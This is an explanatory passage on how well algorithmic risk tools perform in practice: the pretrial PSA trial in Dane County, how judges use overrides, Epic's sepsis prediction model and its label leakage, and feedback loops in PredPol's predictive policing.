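The PSA never decided a case in the trial, but the data still allow a rough estimate of how it would have done. In the group without printouts, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show how they behaved. The judge required cash bail from another 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one.

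Police arrested about 5% of all defendants for violent crime. If, for illustration, 175 of the 195 were not arrested for it, following the PSA would have meant 175 needless demands for cash and 20 fewer missed risks, a net increase of 155 errors. The 89 unknown cases could raise or lower that total by at most 89, so the PSA would make between 66 and 244 more errors than the judge. For more common outcomes, such as any new crime, the same calculation can produce a range that includes zero, which leaves open whether the PSA or the judge makes more errors.

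Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed such ranges by using both groups. Following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants, without clearly catching more of the people who were later arrested or missed court. Whether that makes the judge better depends on how much each error matters. For violent crime, the judge did better if a needless demand for cash counts at least 0.35 times as much as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. The data did not favour the PSA at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each person, though this is weak evidence about current models.

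The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge ordered it in 25%. Some of the PSA's harshness came from a policy choice rather than a poor formula, because the rules that turn scores into recommendations depend on how much risk a county will accept. A county could have set more lenient rules without changing any scores, just as Spain's interior ministry can move VioGén's cut-offs.

### Who gets the benefit of an override

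A score that has almost no effect on average can still affect some people more than others. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score led the judge to treat women more leniently and high-risk men more strictly. The score did not substantially change racial differences in the judge's decisions.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score at bail and made release without payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that pretrial release rose only slightly and that the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that the law widened the gap between black and white defendants. Judges in whiter counties followed the default more often, and individual judges were more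 likely to override it for black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white ones.

Since 2003, Virginia judges have received a risk score when sentencing some people for non-violent crimes, so that low-risk offenders can avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in which judges were more lenient than the score recommended with some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, and gave black defendants longer sentences. The score influenced judges less over time. Departures for age are not necessarily mistakes. Young people get high risk scores because they reoffend more often, but a judge may think a 19-year-old deserves another chance because the judge has a different view of what the sentence is for.

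Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this kind of selective use in the Netherlands. They call it selective adherence, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem was not specific to machines.

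The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on a risk-scoring algorithm. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the study did not compare civil servants before and after the scandal.

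These results complicate Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that the evidence should ease fears of automation bias in courts. They are right that judges, unlike many readers in the medical experiments, do not follow scores blindly. But a judge who usually overrides a score can still accept its harsh advice more readily for some defendants than for others.

### Would a better model make better decisions?

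In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case that a model would choose better than judges which defendants to jail. They trained a machine-learning model on hundreds of thousands of New York City arrests. Outcomes are known only for defendants who were released, which is called the selective labels problem. The study gets around it by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of every 100 similar defendants. If the model picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, it leaves 80 released, as many as the strict judge. Their outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of them cause trouble than among the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better.

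By this kind of comparison, using the model could reduce crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that some of their errors came from inconsistency.

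*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) reports a similar but more cautious conclusion from the same records. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. Letting a model decide the cases where they made these mistakes would improve the results, but whether it should replace judges in all cases depends on how one weighs the different errors.

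The Dane County trial is consistent with the finding that judges make systematic errors, since it shows that the judge made fewer than the PSA would have. The New York model was more flexible than the PSA, and Kleinberg and colleagues compared it with judges at equal jailing rates, whereas the PSA recommended cash bail far more often than the Dane County judge ordered it. The trial is a better guide than the New York study to what happens when judges see a score but still make the decision. If the printout had brought a gain as large as the 24.7% in New York, the judge's error rate should have fallen by roughly 7 percentage points for missed court dates and 10 for new crimes. A trial of this size would probably have detected the 10-point fall but might have missed the 7-point one.

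The gains simulated in New York also require judges to follow the model in cases they would otherwise get wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that, of 62 bail judges, about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges considered aggravating circumstances that the algorithm did not, while the others tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Forbidding all overrides would therefore also prevent those that improve on the algorithm.

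Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) object to the whole approach in *Against Predictive Optimization*. By predictive optimisation they mean using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then basing decisions about them on the predictions. They argue that such uses fail for seven recurring reasons:

1. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions.
2. The recorded outcome may not be the one that matters.
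3. The people a model judges may differ from those in its training data.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
5. Adjusting a model cannot by itself remove differences between groups.
6. Letting people contest decisions properly uses up the promised savings.
7. People change their behaviour in response to the model.

They conclude that developers should have to show that a particular use overcomes these problems before anyone adopts it.

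The trial clearly supports the first reason, because the PSA's ratings have some predictive power but seeing them did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. The fourth reason also fits, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, which means the tools make many errors no matter who uses them. The trial cannot test the second reason, because it measured both the PSA and the judge against recorded arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. Loomis's case illustrates the sixth, since he could contest the facts behind his score but not the formula.

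The trial gives less support to the view that these problems make such scores harmful in practice, since it found no measurable harm overall when judges made the final decision. The same PSA could have done considerable harm in a court that followed its recommendations automatically, because people who posed no risk would have faced cash bail more often. The trial tested only one tool and one set of rules for turning scores into recommendations, so it cannot show that every model would fail. But it supports Wang and colleagues on the burden of proof, because Dane County ran a careful trial, found no clear benefit in the interim data and had already started using the score for everyone.

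## The hospital sepsis alert

Dane County ran a randomized trial of its risk score before showing it to judges in every case. Hundreds of American hospitals, by contrast, were using a sepsis alert before anyone outside the company that built it had published a test of how well it worked.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital have it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and guidelines recommend starting within an hour of recognising it. Each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But sepsis is hard to recognise because other illnesses also cause fever and a fast heartbeat. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used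 AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that it can be very hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. An alert that identified septic patients a few hours before their doctors did could save many lives.

### How the alert reached hospitals

In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which works inside that software. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that the pneumonia researchers turned into a paper version. Every 15 or 20 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.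 Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

By June 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in documents that only customers could see. Epic disputes that the model was secret, since administrators at each customer could look up the full formula and its inputs. Patients, outside researchers and probably most of the doctors and nurses who received the alerts still could not. Administrators could have seen that the inputs included antibiotics, which researchers later suspected was one of the model's main weaknesses.

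### Does the model predict sepsis?

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first published independent test. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's figure. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model produced an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

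In 1,000 such stays, 66 patients would develop sepsis and 181 would trigger an alert, but only 22 would do both. Staff would check 159 patients who would not develop sepsis, while 44 patients would develop it without an alert.

Doctors also recognised many of the 22 without help. The study counted antibiotics as timely if they came before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, and only 183 of the septic patients the model flagged, about 5 in every 1,000 stays, did not get them in time. Staff would therefore check 38 patients for each one whose treatment was late, which would take about three hours at five minutes a check. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, if staff rechecked patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis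 in the next four hours. At the same pace, that would take about nine hours.

In the same report, 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. Together, the figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the septic patients whom doctors treated in time but only 21% of those they treated late, so it was about twice as likely to flag the patients who needed an alert less.

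Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was too low for ordinary ward use. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both points are fair, but a higher threshold would miss more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold cannot improve how well the model ranks patients.

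Tests elsewhere gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Three of the studies tested the first sepsis model, at 11 sites. Its pooled AUROC was 0.65, and results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The pooled average is a poor guide to any one hospital, because results varied widely, even between nine hospitals in a single network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

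Vendors' figures are sometimes accurate. Epic's tool for predicting which patients will deteriorate had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Some sepsis models also stay accurate in new hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke University at four emergency department sites in another health system and found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96. But *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a model trained on American intensive care records fell from 0.84 to 0.67 in Berlin. A hospital therefore cannot know how well a model will work on its patients until it tests the model on them.

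### Does it predict in time?

Suppose a patient develops a fever overnight. At 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. At 9:15 the doctor orders antibiotics. These orders enter the patient's record, and at 9:30 the model's score passes the alert threshold. At 10:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that counts all scores before 10:00 would credit the model with predicting sepsis half an hour in advance, even though the doctor already suspected it at 9:00.

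Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome reaches the model through its inputs. The way Epic built the model made leakage likely. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to find the cases that doctors had noticed, at the time they noticed them. Prompt care showed which patients were in danger, unlike in the pneumonia records, where good care made asthmatics look safe.

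Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from leakage. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, including 3,766 (4.9%) with sepsis. They treated an order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then tested the model three times, each time using patients' highest scores up to a different point.

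| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same as the share among all patients, so staff could have found as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random.

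Some of the fall occurs simply because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay. Septic patients typically had 22 orders on file when clinicians first showed suspicion of sepsis and 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic facts and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the criteria and 0.51 before the first order. The lack of early data may explain a drop of about 0.09, but the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, to below that of the simple model.

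Another objection is that an alert could still speed up treatment after a doctor has ordered a test. When the researchers counted all scores before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, including those after a test order, the AUROC rose only to 0.55. The study covers one hospital, but it suggests that the meta-analysis overestimates the model's performance. Patel and colleagues used the study's figure of 0.62, which includes scores from after doctors had begun to act.

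### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company had replaced its old definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. The new model combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the old formula. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

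*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. The table shows how well it ranked patients before they met the sepsis criteria and before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last two columns show the score at which each health system would catch 60% of the cases and how many of the flagged patients had sepsis.

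| Health system | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order | Threshold for 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

This is a large improvement over the old version, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUROC falls by at most 0.03 when the test excludes scores from after the first order. A hospital should not copy another hospital's threshold, because a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three.

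The model still misses many cases, partly because its scores are unreliable in the first hour if blood count results are not available. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of cases. If they count as missed, the model catches 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory with the settings in the table, rather than 60%.

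The study's definition of sepsis creates another problem, because it counted a case only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed most need an alert, but they would count as not having sepsis, and a correct alert for them would count as a false alarm. Staff were also receiving the new model's alerts during the study. Some alerts may have prompted the orders that then counted as the doctors' own recognition. Others may have led to treatment that prevented sepsis, which would make a correct alert look wrong. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests these effects were small, though all four systems had already been using the old model's alerts.

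Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new version while it ran silently, so that alerts could not influence the results. It ran at three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained it. By the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, its AUROC over 31,951 stays was 0.86. But a nurse has to respond to an alert when it arrives, without knowing whether a higher score will follow. So the researchers also checked, at every hour, how well recent scores separated patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from the rest. By this method the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

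Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. A patient may trigger a false alarm before becoming septic, and the pause then silences the later, correct alert.

The results in Boston might have been better if the hospitals had retrained the model. Wong and colleagues also tested individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis in the next four hours. Their method probably overstates the model's accuracy because it pools scores from all stages of a hospital stay. In Boston, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so a model can do well on pooled data partly by giving new arrivals higher scores. Even so, staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

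### Does acting on the alert help?

An accurate, early alert does not help patients if staff ignore it. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that Epic's first model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. Even an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may speed up treatment if it reaches someone else who can get the drugs ready.

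A randomized trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) supports this. In it, 598 emergency patients received either usual care or care in which a sepsis warning appeared in the record and went to the department's pharmacist. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Because patients were assigned at random, other changes at the hospital cannot explain the difference, but the trial cannot separate the model's effect from the pharmacist's.

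The 42-minute gap is close to a figure that Epic cites for its own model. Responding to Kamran and colleagues in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic said that hospitals had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without using more of them. The warning in the trial therefore probably came from the same model that did so badly in Michigan. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that the model did not get antibiotics to patients any sooner, so the benefit may depend on what a hospital does with the alert.

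Epic also cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis. Odds make a change sound larger than it is. If deaths fall from 10 to 6 in every 100 patients, the odds fall by 43%, but only four more patients survive. In 2021 the company had cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

Comparisons of death rates before and after a hospital adopts an alert can mislead, because the alert may change which patients staff record as having sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where an alert prompted nurses to call a team meeting about the child. The model predicted less well than its vendor had reported, but children received fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. They also received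 antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though that difference could be due to chance.

The 30-day death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could also be due to chance. But staff recorded sepsis in 0.28% of visits before the change and 0.34% after. If the alert led them to identify milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved nobody. As a share of all visits, deaths among these children barely changed, from about 17 to 16 per 100,000.

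Better evidence that alerts save lives comes from adult hospitals. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied a model called COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego and estimated that it reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points. This was another before-and-after study, and it covered only 145 days with the alert. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients but could not rule out the effects of other changes in care.

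The largest of these studies, by Adams and colleagues (2022), followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. The main analysis covered 6,877 septic patients the system flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

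All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones rather than an alert with no alert. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert quickly, and that patient would have received prompt treatment without it. Patients with unusual symptoms may wait longer and also be harder to save. The result is consistent with early treatment helping, and TREWS may well have caused some of the 3.3-point difference, but part of it probably comes from patients whose doctors needed no alert.

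The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared Bayesian Health's device based on TREWS on 30 April 2026. This clearance means the agency considers the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lower standard than showing that it saves lives. Clinicians may not rely on the device alone to judge whether a patient has sepsis. According to Innolitics' *K250680* (2026), it is also not validated for children, maternity patients, trauma patients who are not yet stable or anyone within 90 minutes of surgery.

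The company says its device is the first the agency has cleared to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The result from Adams and colleagues cannot confirm that the device does so, because the result concerns alerts that came before antibiotics, and doctors often order tests before antibiotics. In the Michigan records, the first order was a lactate test or a blood culture in about two-thirds of cases.

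## Police patrols sent where crime was recorded before

When someone sells drugs on a street where no officer is present, the police database usually shows no crime there. A forecast that decides where officers go therefore also influences which crimes they record, and those records feed the next forecast. By contrast, when a sepsis alert misses a patient, ward staff will usually notice because the patient still gets sicker. nH Predict's forecasts could create a feedback loop by changing how long patients stayed, but a policing forecast can create one without changing crime itself, because it affects what officers observe.

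### What the software predicted

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold American police forces daily maps of small areas where it expected crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method, which they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two members of the team co-founded PredPol. Their program divided each police division into squares 150 metres wide and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It borrowed its formula from research on earthquakes, which treats each shock as raising the chance of aftershocks nearby:

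λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in one square at time t, μ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum is over earlier crimes in that square, which occurred at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω controls how fast this effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the square's expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by about half as much a week later.

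Every morning the program re-estimated these quantities from the past 365 days of records and listed the 20 squares with the highest rates, and officers visited these squares when they had time. The formula uses only recorded crime, so a square where nobody records crime gets a low rate however much occurs there.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is to give a district with 60% of the crime 60% of the patrols.

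Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the run below, the first four discoveries all happen to come from A.

| Discoveries so far | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 83% |

A streak like this is common. The first four discoveries all come from the same district 40% of the time (2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5), against 12.5% if the officer chose the district each morning by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is a 50% chance that one of two identical districts ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols.

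A longer record reduces the drift but preserves old imbalances. If police start with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B only because they used to patrol A more, A's share of recorded crime will settle near 60%, with about a 2% chance of settling below 50%.

Ensign and colleagues prove that when two districts have different crime rates, the one with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. In their example, an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, so B should get 52% of the patrols, but its share approaches 100%.

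That could take a very long time. A district with twice as many records gets twice as many visits, so each district's total grows like a bank balance, with A earning 10% interest and B 11%. Leaving chance aside, whenever A's total grows by a factor of g, B's grows by a factor of g^1.1. If B had twice as much crime as A, its total would grow by a factor of g². The table starts both districts at 100 records.

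| Records in A | Records in B, rates 10% and 11% | B's share of patrols | Records in B, rates 10% and 20% | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 214 | 52% | 400 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1,259 | 56% | 10,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 15,849 | 61% | 1,000,000 | 99% |

In both cases B's share reaches the correct value (52% or 67%) and keeps rising. With the small difference, A's record would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its speed. Forecasting systems can drift faster than this urn because they discard old records, so each new discovery shifts the forecast more.

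### Oakland's drug records

The best-known evidence for such a loop is a simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug offences and used a national health survey to estimate drug use across Oakland, California. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

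Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent targeted patrols to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This result involves no feedback, since the formula only repeated the pattern in the old records. To test for a feedback loop, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predicted gap between targeted and other places then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how a loop could work but not how strong it would be.

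The survey-based estimates place drug use where users live, which may not be where they take drugs. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. She adds that the feedback loop would appear even if the estimates were wrong, because the extra crime police find in targeted places makes the data unrepresentative.

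Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the same data, using the two areas with the most drug records. The first had 609 records and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, and the second had 379 records and an estimated 2.82 incidents. In proportion to estimated drug use, the first area should have received 57% of the patrols. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted every day, to imitate a system that gradually discards old data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first area.

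### Discounting what patrols find

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share where patrols go more often. If police go to A on 90% of days, the system keeps each discovery in A with a probability of 10% and each discovery in B with a probability of 90%.

Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to either district. In 1,000 days they visit A 900 times and find 90 crimes, and visit B 100 times and find 10. The discount keeps 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B, leaving 9 from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. If A had twice B's crime rate, officers would find 180 crimes there and the system would keep 18, compared with 9 from B. Police can filter the data this way even if the forecasting software is secret. In simulations with the discount, the urn model settled at the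 right shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which would be false if they searched people more readily in one district. It also assumes that the system chooses patrols at random with known probabilities and that every district has some chance of a visit. PredPol's list of 20 squares did not work that way. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the squares listed on one day reappeared the next day, and 62% were still listed a month later. A square with no chance of a directed patrol produces no discoveries from such patrols to weight.

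### Do victims' reports break the loop?

The developers reply that their systems do not use drug arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, say that most such programs rely on crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any feedback loop would favour places where people call the police. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that attribute about 80% of crime reports to victims or witnesses and about 6% to police on the scene.

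The urn model supports much of this reply. Reports arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer goes. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives Oakland's first area 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 57%. If discoveries make up only about 6% of the records, the error is less than half a percentage point. The runaway loop is therefore mainly a danger for offences that police find themselves, such as drug possession.

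This calculation assumes that victims everywhere are equally likely to report a crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, dropped that assumption in a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá, where reporting rates differ between districts. The predicted hot spots moved away from some districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people reported more. If victims report 50 of 100 burglaries in one district and 64 of 80 in another, a model will rank the second district higher, and more data of the same kind will not correct the ranking. In the United States the error may not always run in the direction critics expect, since a 2012 government report found that black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than others to report a crime.

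Police used hot-spot maps before they had forecasting software, so the software should be compared with those maps. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of both in Baltimore. The maps produced similar feedback loops, so dropping the software would not by itself remove the loop. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some versions the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods.

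### What happened in the field

The trials in Los Angeles and Kent compared the program with human crime analysts. In Los Angeles tests where officers did not act on the predictions being scored, the program's squares contained 4.7% of the targeted crimes, against 2.1% for the analyst's squares and 1.0% for squares chosen at random. In three Los Angeles divisions, the team randomly chose each day whether patrol officers received the program's map or the analyst's. It reported a 7.4% reduction in crime from patrols using the program's map and no significant reduction from those using the analyst's.

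The 7.4% comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the marked squares with days when they spent less. Officers went there when they were free, and they are probably busier on days with more crime, which would make the patrols look more effective than they were. Comparing days randomly assigned to the program or the analyst avoids this problem. Foothill division recorded 346 targeted crimes on the program's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62. Southwest recorded 981 with the program and 986 with the analyst, over 117 days each, and North Hollywood recorded 8.7 and 8.9 a day. Crime was about 1% lower with the program, a difference that chance could easily explain. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot establish that the program reduced crime more than the analysts did.

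The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when patrols followed the program and days when they followed the analysts. This does not show that arrests were unbiased, since the analysts' patrols could have been biased too. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the program's squares as inside the analysts', though not more in proportion to the crime recorded there. The program did not learn from arrests, but in one that did, the extra arrests could send more patrols to the same places and lead to still more arrests there.

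Other field trials gave mixed results. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) tested a different model in Louisiana and found no statistically significant fall in crime. The National Institute of Justice suggests that the trial may have been too small to detect one, that police may not have carried out the programme properly, or that the theory behind the programme was wrong. Akpinar and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh trial in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. In Philadelphia, marked cars in predicted areas seemed to reduce property crime, but the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions review concluded that the experiment as a whole did not have its intended effects.

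The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of Geolitica's 2018 predictions with crimes later reported to police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people that used the software. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5%, matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. The software made about 80 predictions a day, while the city never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day.

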